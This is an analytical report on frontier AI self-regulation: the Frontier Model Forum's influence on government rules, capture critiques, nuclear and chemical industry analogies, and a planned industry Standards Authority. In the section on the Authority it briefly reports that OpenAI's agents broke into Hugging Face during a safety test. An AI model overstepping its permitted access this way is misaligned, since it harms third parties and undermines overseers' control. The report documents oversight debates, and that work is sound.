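The table also shows that the Forum did not make the Seoul text stricter. Its April summary mentions limits on development but not the promise to give up on a model that a company can't make safe enough. The summary is only an outline, and the Forum covered such decisions in its longer reports, but a legislator who used the summary as a checklist would have missed the strongest part of the pledge.

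### How much came from the Forum

The Forum's wording most closely matches a government text in the definition of frontier AI. In July 2023, the Forum's founders defined frontier models as those that "can perform a wide variety of tasks" and exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing models. Three months later, the UK Government used the same phrase about tasks in its own definition, but included models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The Seoul text is almost identical to the UK's.

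Adding "match or" fixed the flaw in the founders' definition, which had excluded every model already in use. British officials gave no source for their version, and both definitions could have come from an earlier one. But the wording is unusual enough that the Forum's announcement probably influenced the British definition, directly or indirectly. That influence affected which models a framework covers and had little effect on what the framework contains.

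The name used in California is weaker evidence of the Forum's influence. Earlier drafts of SB 53 used the term from SB 1047, "safety and security protocol", for the document. The final law uses "frontier AI framework", the name the Forum had adopted a few months before. Legislators could have taken it from the Forum, but Meta had used the same name for its own policy since February 2025.

SB 53 may give the Forum more influence. It requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks, and few bodies are better placed to say what the industry agrees on. A company could cite a Forum brief to show that it had met this requirement. The law does not name the Forum or make its guidance binding, so a company could also cite another source or explain why it had taken a different approach.

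The Forum's reports came too late to shape the basic design of the EU code. The drafters published their first version on 14 November 2024, six days after the Forum's guide to the components of a framework. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* appeared in March 2025, more than a month before the Forum's first technical report. The Forum could still have affected details in the final version.

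METR was involved at more stages. It proposed the idea, helped Anthropic with the first policy, compared the policies that followed, and wrote a template for complying with the EU code and SB 53. The Forum cites METR's 2023 proposal as a starting point for the field. It also cites a review of company frameworks by Marie Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI safety institute, which is part of the government that had helped bring those frameworks about.

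Individuals also carried ideas between governments. CSIS notes that Bengio publicly supported SB 1047 before he helped write the EU code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice chair for another part of the code and a co-author of the California report. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI also gave their views directly to the people writing several of these texts, and Anthropic published its own proposal for a transparency law while states were debating their bills. Because these companies did not need to go through the Forum, its separate contribution is hard to measure.

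### Who led whom

SB 53 is the best evidence that states adopted what industry had already written. The legislature described frameworks as existing industry practice, and CSIS found that bills that "mirror industrial practice" became law while the most demanding ones failed. Industry opposition also affected what legislators left out. California legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York legislators removed a similar requirement from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition.

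The Bletchley request and the Seoul pledge better support the view that states asked for the documents first. Governments set the deadlines, and most companies wrote detailed frameworks only after they promised to. The EU code also supports this view, because independent experts drafted it and kept a requirement for outside testing that companies disliked. Even in California, the companies had not volunteered to pay fines for breaking their own policies.

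METR doesn't fit well into either account, because it is neither a developer nor a government and had the idea before either asked for it. CSIS calls the process "coevolution" because many of the same people worked on several texts at once. The term is accurate, but it does little to explain who got their way. States are the main reason most large developers now have a framework, but companies had more influence on how little California requires it to contain.

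METR predicted that outsiders would demand higher standards than companies had set for themselves. This has happened in Europe and in Illinois, where a 2026 law requires third-party evaluation. California mostly holds each company to its own framework, so the quality of that framework matters a great deal. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 company frameworks and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. The median score was about 18%. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, so even a law requiring all of those practices would leave companies well short of a full score.

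## The case against standards written by the industry, and the evidence

Critics objected to the Forum as soon as the companies announced it. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, criticized the focus on fears that machines will come alive, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech's 'Frontier Model Forum' Tackles 'Responsible AI'*, which drew on the Financial Times. Other skeptics thought the companies wanted to avoid stronger government rules. Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI* called the Forum an "industry club" and was sarcastic about how well self-regulation works. Confino (2023), writing in Fortune, described it as a trade organization that hoped to help craft regulation. Zakrzewski and Tiku's *AI companies form new safety body, while Congress plays catch up*, in the Washington Post, reported that policymakers were still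 debating whether the US needed an AI regulator.

Bender objects to the Forum's choice of risks, while Harrison Dupré's joke applies to self-regulation in any industry. Outsiders can't check the suspicion that the founders wanted to avoid regulation, because it concerns their motives. If they hoped to avoid regulation altogether, they failed, because the EU, California and New York have since made rules for frontier models. But they could still have hoped for weak rules.

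Later critics have also had different targets. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) argues that the largest AI companies' control of the narrative and of regulation threatens the rule of law. Barton-Cooper and Gleave make a narrower request that the Forum could easily grant, asking members to publish how much they use its warning channel.

### Control of expertise and the agenda

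Regulatory capture is the steering of public rules toward the interests of the firms they should govern. Applied to the Forum, the argument goes like this:

1. Officials know less about frontier models than developers do, so they ask developers for help.
2. Developers have a financial interest in which risks the rules cover and how strict the rules are.
3. Whoever supplies the definitions and the list of options influences the decision, even if officials then choose freely.
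4. So rules that officials build from industry material will tend to favor the industry over the public.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, supports the first two premises. It argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. But it draws a different conclusion, warning that lawmakers who rush to regulate may expose the public to capture. People can therefore cite the risk of capture to argue for either stricter rules or fewer rules.

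Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define capture as requiring both industry influence and a result that goes against the public interest. By this definition, a company that persuades an agency to fix a badly designed test has influenced policy without capturing it.

The researchers interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts worked in government, universities, advocacy groups, think tanks and similar organizations, and none worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose models. The researchers showed them a list of ways that companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence through academia in ten and control of information in nine.

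Several answers describe things the Forum does. Its main product is a consensus among six of the largest developers, expressed in technical language. One expert thought that documents such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy had in effect set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", where their opponents know less. Another expert called industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments often defer to it.

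Yet most of the interviewees did not think that companies had already captured US AI policy. They mainly feared that rules would be too weak or would never arrive. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, which is the form of capture that economists first described. The interviews are limited as evidence because the researchers did not choose the experts at random, the list may have prompted some answers, and the totals count how many experts named a channel rather than how much it changed policy. The interviews also took place before the Forum published most of its guidance.

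NIST's guidelines on misuse are a better test of the Forum's own influence. The Forum made four requests about them, and only one clearly succeeded. The capture argument is therefore stronger against the member companies, which also lobby and submit comments on their own behalf, than against the Forum.

Defenders can reply that excluding the industry would not leave a neutral group in charge. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that companies could capture a central government regulator too. It adds that many established groups, including lawyers, the healthcare industry and media companies, have their own reasons to influence the rules because AI threatens their income. AI companies also have knowledge that regulators need, which is why Wei and colleagues agree that some industry participation is desirable.

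This is a good reason to listen to developers, but not to rely on them alone. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, funded from outside the industry. One of their interviewees thought outsiders most need access at the start, before anyone has drafted a law, because the first framing is hard to change later. The Forum publishes much of its work at about that stage.

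### Writing down what companies already do

A second argument accepts that the Forum describes its members' practices accurately, and objects to turning the description into a standard:

1. The Forum publishes what all six members can accept, which is mostly what they already do or have discussed.
2. Current practice falls well short of what the risks call for.
3. So a law that adopted the Forum's guidance would change little about how its members behave.

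The former staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies might want this outcome because they would avoid new compliance costs while their competitors would have to catch up.

The best evidence for the second premise comes from *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which gave company frameworks low scores. Researchers at the non-profit SaferAI adapted the 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. None of the companies had a real process for finding unforeseen kinds of risk. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Only Anthropic described in detail a role similar to an executive risk officer, a senior manager responsible for risk.

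This is a demanding standard, since airlines and nuclear plants have had decades to develop their methods. The researchers also graded documents, and a company may do more than it publishes or less than it promises. But companies could close some of the gaps without a breakthrough in AI research, for example by appointing a risk officer. The difference between typical and best practice was largest in governance, where the median score was 20% and a company that copied the best existing provisions would have scored 75%.

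A defender can answer that writing down existing practices is still useful if legislators choose the best ones. Codifying a practice also makes it harder to abandon. xAI included specific capability thresholds in its draft framework but removed them from the final version in August 2025. By then it had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. A law that only held xAI to its draft would have made a difference.

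The answer works better for individual company frameworks than for the Forum's guidance. A text that all six companies can accept is likely to be closer to their common minimum than to the best practice among them, so a legislator who wants the best practices has to read each company's framework.

### Promises that nobody checks

The last of the three arguments would apply even if the standards were excellent:

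1. Keeping a safety promise can be expensive, for instance if it delays a product.
2. The Forum does not appear to inspect its members or to penalize any that break their promises.
3. Outsiders usually can't see enough to do so themselves.
4. So a company will be tempted to break a promise when keeping it costs the most, and will have less reason to keep it if it suspects that its rivals won't keep theirs.

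The White House commitments of 2023 allow a partial test. Seven companies made eight promises the week before the Forum launched, and nine more signed later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores each company on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the promises, using public evidence from the company up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently. They agreed on about 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

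The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta, scored zero on protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had public evidence of sharing non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its promise, which doesn't prove the company broke it. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about their security, for example. But the White House had not set up any way to check, so the public couldn't tell a company that kept a promise quietly from one that ignored it.

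More recent evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute campaigned in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models, so it is not a neutral source, but an outside panel of seven experts graded the nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a company survey. The institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached dangerous limits. Some had made the promise depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

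All four companies belong to the Forum, and their retreat is roughly what the argument predicts. It also weakens the objection to codifying existing practice, because a law that had codified the members' earlier pledges would now require more than their current frameworks do. Anthropic did publish the new version of its policy in February 2026, so critics could see and criticize the change. That is better than breaking a promise secretly, but it does little to protect anyone who was relying on the original promise.

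### Whether Forum members do better

Forum members outscored other companies in all three assessments:

| Assessment | What the researchers scored | Forum members | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence of keeping White House promises, to the end of 2024 | 74.4% average | 40.7% average |
| *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* | The text of company frameworks in 2025 | 24% average | 14% average |
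| Future of Life Institute | Overall safety practices, to June 2026 | First to fourth place (Amazon and Microsoft not rated) | Fifth to ninth place |

The pattern is consistent, but it can't show that the Forum made its members safer. Companies have to publish safety guidelines and support safety research before they can join, so the Forum selects companies that would score well anyway. Its members also include some of the world's richest companies, which can afford large safety teams.

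The White House scores have further problems. All six members signed in the first round, and early signatories generally scored higher. Inflection, the only early signatory outside the Forum, scored just 36.7%, but most of its staff had left for Microsoft in March 2024. Some promises made little sense for companies such as Salesforce, which mostly use other firms' models. One of the 30 questions was whether a company belonged to a body that shares information about risks, and the researchers awarded that point largely for Forum membership. Taking the point away from every member would reduce the gap by only about three percentage points, from 34 to 30.

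The other two comparisons are less striking than they first appear. G42, which is not a member, scored 24% for its framework, higher than four of the Forum's six members, but SaferAI had helped G42 write it. In the half year after the institute's previous index, from December 2025, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta was a member the whole time, so something other than membership must have caused its rise.

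Even the top company in the 2026 index, Anthropic, earned only a C+, or 2.66 out of 4, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East lists failing grades for xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33). Mistral came last although it is based in the EU, which has some of the strictest AI rules.

A fairer test would compare companies before and after they joined. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, but nobody appears to have scored them and similar non-members the same way before and after that date. Such a test would still provide little evidence, because it would include only two companies that joined.

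### What happened in the chemical industry

Some scholars think an industry association can improve its members' behavior without formal penalties. Companies might embarrass laggards in front of their peers, adopt new shared norms, or learn better methods from each other. The American chemical industry tried this approach for more than a decade.

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a program that all its members had to join. A board member of the association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies had to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but they chose their own targets and graded their own progress once a year.

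King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared participants with the rest of the industry using government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then judged each plant by how far its emissions were above or below the level they estimated to be normal for its size and branch of the industry.

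Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to belong to the program. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, relative to similar plants. King and Lenox were cautious about this second finding because it lost statistical significance when they controlled for lasting differences between companies. Few companies joined or left during those years, which made any effect of joining hard to detect. The safest reading is that the program did not speed up its members' improvement. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise great progress even though non-members did at least as well.

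Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reached a harsher conclusion with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. After correcting for companies' choice of whether to join, they estimated that participation in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants. Accidents seem to have been less common at participating plants over the same years, so the program may have worked better against them.

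The Forum resembles the chemical industry's Responsible Care program in its early years. Its guidance mostly covers what companies should do, not what results they must achieve. Members assess themselves, and antitrust law makes it risky for an association of competitors to punish one of them. But Responsible Care attracted poor performers, who could hide among more than a hundred other participants. The Forum seems to attract companies with above-average scores, and reporters and researchers watch all six members closely.

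### What happened in the nuclear industry

American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. INPO sends teams, including staff from other companies' plants, to inspect each plant on site. In slides for Stanford's CISAC, James Ellis, a former head of INPO, credits its success partly to numerical grades, confidentiality, pressure from other companies and effects on insurance rates. Utility executives sit on INPO's board, so industry control doesn't always make a safety body weak. According to a presentation published by CSIS, the industry helps develop the standards, and INPO decides. But the Forum lacks this division of labor.

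The companies had strong reasons to cooperate. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), says they recognized that any one company's actions affected them all. The federal Price-Anderson Act also makes them share the cost of a major accident at any American reactor. Devanney, a blogger who is very critical of the NRC, calls this arrangement a "suicide pact" and argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

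INPO also has a regulator behind it, the NRC, which licenses plants and can fine their owners. In 1991, the GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *Nuclear Regulation* that INPO had no legal authority over the companies, and that the NRC did not routinely use INPO's reports in place of its own inspections. King and Lenox quote the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They note that INPO twice gave its assessment of a plant to the NRC, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

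Rees judges INPO a success in *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of the organization. His evidence is weaker than the evidence on Responsible Care in one respect, because INPO covered the whole industry and there were no non-members to compare with members. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so INPO's separate effect is about as hard to measure as the Forum's.

INPO's secrecy has also drawn criticism. The consumer group Public Citizen compared 56 of INPO's confidential reports with the NRC's public assessments. It found problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor made public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*. Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections* reports that the group accused the NRC of abandoning tough regulation. When an industry body has good inspectors, the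 regulator may be tempted to do less.

### Which conditions the Forum meets

| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | The Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection by peers | Yes, on site | No, companies graded themselves | No known inspections, though members can share test findings |
| Penalties | Low grades, higher insurance costs, a report to the regulator | Expulsion in theory, but no expulsions for poor performance | None made public |
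| A regulator behind the body | The NRC | None that enforced the codes | Partial, through state and EU law |
| Shared exposure to one firm's accident | Shared liability and reputation | Shared reputation | Shared reputation and the threat of new laws |

The Forum is weakest on inspection and penalties. It could start with inspection, for instance by having engineers from two members review a third member's tests. Companies would worry about exposing trade secrets. Nuclear companies were able to open their plants to each other partly because they competed less than AI companies do. Independent reviewers would avoid some of that problem. Andrew King, who studied Responsible Care with Lenox, writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the more successful programs often use third parties to check compliance.

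Regulatory backing for the Forum is harder to assess. California can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. But neither power has a known connection to the Forum, whereas INPO could take a bad assessment of a plant to an agency that already inspected it.

A disaster involving one company's model could bring strict new laws for everyone, so the Forum's members share some risk. However, they don't insure each other, and a company might gain customers from a rival's accident. The accident could also happen at xAI or a Chinese developer, over which the Forum has no influence. The Forum's small size helps, since six companies can watch each other more easily than the chemical association's 180 could.

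INPO is also the best evidence for the Forum's defenders. The people who ran reactors knew the most about running them safely, and they created a serious inspection system without waiting for a law. AI developers have a similar advantage in knowledge, and their voluntary frameworks gave legislators something to build on. The nuclear case suggests that an industry can write good standards for itself if someone checks them and a regulator can act on the results.

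The presidential commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered recommending this combination for offshore drilling, with an organization like INPO working "in addition to strong federal regulation", according to Claims Journal (2010). INPO and the NRC still work together and jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

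The Forum could also change, as Responsible Care did when it added outside audits. Nearly 1,200 chemical facilities now undergo these audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025). But the industry took more than a decade to introduce them, and the evidence is mixed on whether they reduced pollution.

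## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, three of the Forum's four founders, are planning a second industry body that could do some of the checking the Forum doesn't do. Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (the Authority). The plan draws on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The companies originally wanted federal oversight too, but the current plan has none.

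Most of the public details come from unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September 2026. The sources expected a launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. As of early December, the companies do not appear to have announced a launch date, a charter or a chief executive.

### How the plan lost its regulator

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body on 14 July 2026. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy summarize the idea in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but once the process had been shown to work, it would be required to deploy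 a model in the United States.

Three days after Hassabis published his proposal, Bloomberg reported that the Trump White House was reviewing a FINRA-style plan developed with the involvement of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Officials drafted an executive order, but it stalled. Reports give two explanations, which could both be true. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Li Jia (李佳), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on a Chinese financial news site that also draws on The Information, attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

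According to Li, the White House then told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government got more involved. This weakens the suspicion that the three companies invented the Authority to avoid a regulator, because they had asked for a government role and failed to get one, though they may still find the industry-led version more comfortable.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks were under way before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). A recent accident during a safety test had added to the pressure. OpenAI's agents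 had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code.

None of the three companies appears to have explained why they didn't give the Forum these powers instead. One likely reason is that the Forum works by consensus among six companies, including Meta, whose chief executive had opposed a new regulator. Three companies that already want common standards can move faster. Microsoft, the Forum's other founder, is not among the reported planners.

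### What the Authority would do

Li lists four planned functions:

- **Testing:** support checks by third parties before a developer deploys a model.
- **Incident reporting:** set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- **Existing promises:** specify how companies should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made.
- **Auditors:** decide what qualifications auditing organizations and individual auditors need.

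The planners had not decided whether the Authority should also test models. CAISI already does some testing for the government, but some members of the working group doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complex tests. They wanted the Authority to supplement CAISI's testing, though nobody had settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

The Authority would also decide which models count as frontier models. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected in the first round of assessments, but the standards could cover them later if their models reached the threshold. Meta already belongs to the Forum, so the two bodies could disagree about which developers are at the frontier.

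It is unclear how the Authority would enforce its standards. Li describes the plan as a mechanism with more enforcement power than the Forum has. However, now財經's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*, a Hong Kong report, says the standards would be voluntary, and Stan notes that nobody has specified the enforcement powers. The Authority might publish a failed assessment or withdraw an auditor's accreditation, which could hurt a company's reputation but would not stop it from releasing a model.

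### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after the report on the Authority, six companies signed a separate voluntary agreement at the White House, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

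Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other". But the four layers mostly require each company to police itself, with help from an auditor it hires. Zuckerberg and Huang had opposed a new regulator, but they were willing to have their companies accept this arrangement.

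The accord had no deadlines until December, when a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force agreed on dates with the signatories. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

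If the Authority opens in early 2027, the signatories will have chosen their auditors before it has decided who is qualified. A company could then be reluctant to replace an auditor that failed to meet the new standard, and the Authority might be tempted to write a standard that the existing auditors could meet.

The government's task force also told AI companies to report rogue behavior when it began work in October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The Authority's planned reporting rules could make these incident reports more consistent, or they could leave companies with two sets of instructions.

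### How it compares with the Forum and FINRA

FINRA is private, but much of its power comes from federal law. A firm that sells securities to the American public generally has to join. FINRA writes rules, examines its members, and can fine, suspend or expel them. The SEC approves most changes to those rules and can overturn FINRA's penalties.

| | The Forum | Hassabis's proposal | The Authority, as reported | FINRA |
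|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Six developers, by choice | Frontier developers, by choice at first and later as a condition of US deployment | Undecided; three companies are planning it | Brokerage firms, generally by law |
| Powers | Publishes guidance and runs a warning channel | Tests models before release | Sets standards and auditors' qualifications; might test models | Writes rules, examines firms and punishes violations |
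| Funding | Members' fees | Mostly industry | Not reported | Industry |
| Public supervision | None | On FINRA's model | None | The SEC |

The Authority would copy FINRA's functions without the legal backing that makes them effective. A broker can lose most of its business if FINRA expels it, but a developer that left the Authority could keep selling its models unless its customers or a government cared about the standards.

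Government supervision also gives a self-regulator some protection from antitrust law. In 1959, the New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to two Texas securities dealers that were not members, without giving the dealers an explanation or a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled against the exchange in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), partly because the SEC had no power to review such a decision. Without a public supervisor, an Authority that told its members to stop dealing with an uncertified rival could face a similar lawsuit.

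No report appears to say what would happen to the Forum. It could keep its private warning channel and go on publishing guidance, which the Authority could turn into testable standards. This division of labor would be sensible because companies may share weaknesses more freely with a body that doesn't assess them. But the Forum might lose influence if its three most safety-focused members moved the important negotiations elsewhere. One person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new body, and doubted that another one would solve much.

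### Guston's criteria

The Authority would be well placed to create boundary objects. A developer could use an accredited auditor's report to reassure customers, while an agency could use the same report to decide which models to examine itself. Reports filed under the incident-reporting rules could work similarly if companies used them to find common faults and officials used them to see which harms were becoming more frequent.

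It is harder to judge whether people from both sides would take part. Li names several people under consideration for chief executive, chair or science adviser:

- Sriram Krishnan, a former AI policy adviser in the Trump White House
- Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden
- Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state
- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and investor
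- Beth Barnes, the founder and head of METR
- Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation

The planners had not formally approached everyone on the list, and some may no longer be under consideration. Krishnan, Prabhakar and Rice know how governments work but no longer represent one. Christiano has a role on each side of the boundary. This fits Guston's idea of participation, but it would be a conflict of interest if the Authority assessed OpenAI's models.

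The plan is weakest on accountability. Under FINRA's model, a public agency can reject the self-regulator's rules or reverse its decisions. Without such an agency, the Authority would answer only to the industry. Enforcement powers would not make it answer to the public, so it could end up with more power than the Forum but no more accountability. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations also had real power over its industry, but it worked alongside a federal regulator that could shut down a plant.

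Directors from outside the industry would help. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out that public members outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board. Critics still worry about "composition drift", in which the public members' conflicts of interest gradually change and pull the board away from public priorities.

Federal oversight would have risks of its own. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at CAISI, which the administration had renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A standards body under such an agency could face pressure to go easy on a favored company or be harsh with a critic. This risk is a stronger argument for giving the supervisor some independence from the White House, as the SEC was designed to have, than for having no supervisor.

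### Would the standards protect large companies?

Smaller companies worry that the Authority's standards could become a barrier to entry. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with the leading American developers, accused those developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times reported that he accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few companies deciding what they are and whom they protect.

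If a full assessment cost $10 million regardless of the developer's size, it would equal 0.05% of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 10% for one that earns $100 million. A large company might welcome the expense if it kept a smaller rival out of the market.

Developers of open-weight models publish their model weights, so anyone can run the models on their own computers. The developers can't monitor all those users or add a safeguard to every copy. If the Authority required developers to monitor users for misuse, a company that sells access through its own servers could comply, but an open-weight developer could not. The requirement might still be justified for a very dangerous model, but there is a risk that companies with closed models would write it to cover all models because they could easily comply.

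The damage might be limited, because most small developers don't train frontier models, so a carefully drawn threshold would exclude them, and because the standards would start out voluntary. But voluntary standards can become hard to avoid if large customers, insurers or government buyers insist on them. California already requires large developers to explain how they use industry-consensus best practices, and the Authority's standards would be an obvious candidate for those practices.

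Leaving many open-source developers out of the first round would spare them the cost for a while, but it could also exclude them from the discussions that determine what they must do later. The Authority could reduce this risk by giving them a vote on the standards before it assesses their models, and by charging fees according to revenue.

### The case for an industry body, and how to design one

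Hassabis argued that funding "would need to be substantial and likely mostly come from industry" to attract the best technical staff and pay for computing power. This argument is strong for testing, which is expensive. Supporters can also argue that under a common standard, a company that delays a model for more tests would have less reason to fear falling behind, because its main rivals would have to run the same tests. An industry body could also start work within months.

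Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the White House accord in many ways a positive step toward a self-regulatory standard in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026). He also says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also thought a FINRA-style body could be a reasonable answer to a real coordination problem, but they assumed it would report to the SEC. Nguyen was previously the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser. On independence, all three were mainly concerned that developers would be paying for their own evaluations. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis because the companies that issued securities paid for the ratings. An agency that gave low ratings risked losing customers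 to a more generous one.

They recommend splitting three jobs among separate organizations with separate funding. One body would define "safe" and "tested" without money from AI companies. The industry would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that runs AI benchmarks. Evaluation would be separate from both.

This advice answers much of Hassabis's argument about money. Large-scale testing needs a lot of computing power, but writing a standard mainly needs a modest number of experts, whom governments or foundations could afford to pay. The reported plan would instead have the Authority write standards and approve auditors, and possibly test models too. If it did all three with industry money, one group of companies would be funding the standards, the approval of auditors and some of the testing.

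Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy raise several other problems that the Authority would inherit:

- **Access:** Outside evaluators currently see a model only if its developer agrees, usually under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time. An independent body is of limited use if a company can refuse to show it the model.
- **Security:** A body with early access to every leading developer's models would be an exceptional target for spies. Its findings could themselves be national security secrets, which FINRA's examinations never are.
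- **Legitimacy:** Allied governments may not accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards. The public may not trust it either if it ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.
- **Measurement:** A certificate describes a model at one moment, but developers keep changing their systems, and the science of testing them is unsettled.

Guaranteed access seems the most urgent. The three founders could grant it by contract without waiting for a law. If they refused, it would be an early sign that they wanted the Authority's approval more than its scrutiny.

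Congress may give the government a larger role. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. A blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would let others assist the government but not replace it as the central regulator.

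None of these proposals is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect, so the Authority could be operating well before a public regulator is. MONITOR and the FRONTIER Act, the third bill, both rely on independent verification organizations to assess models. If either passed, the new regulator could adopt the Authority's qualifications for auditors or write its own. Adopting them would save time but let the industry choose the starting point for public rules.
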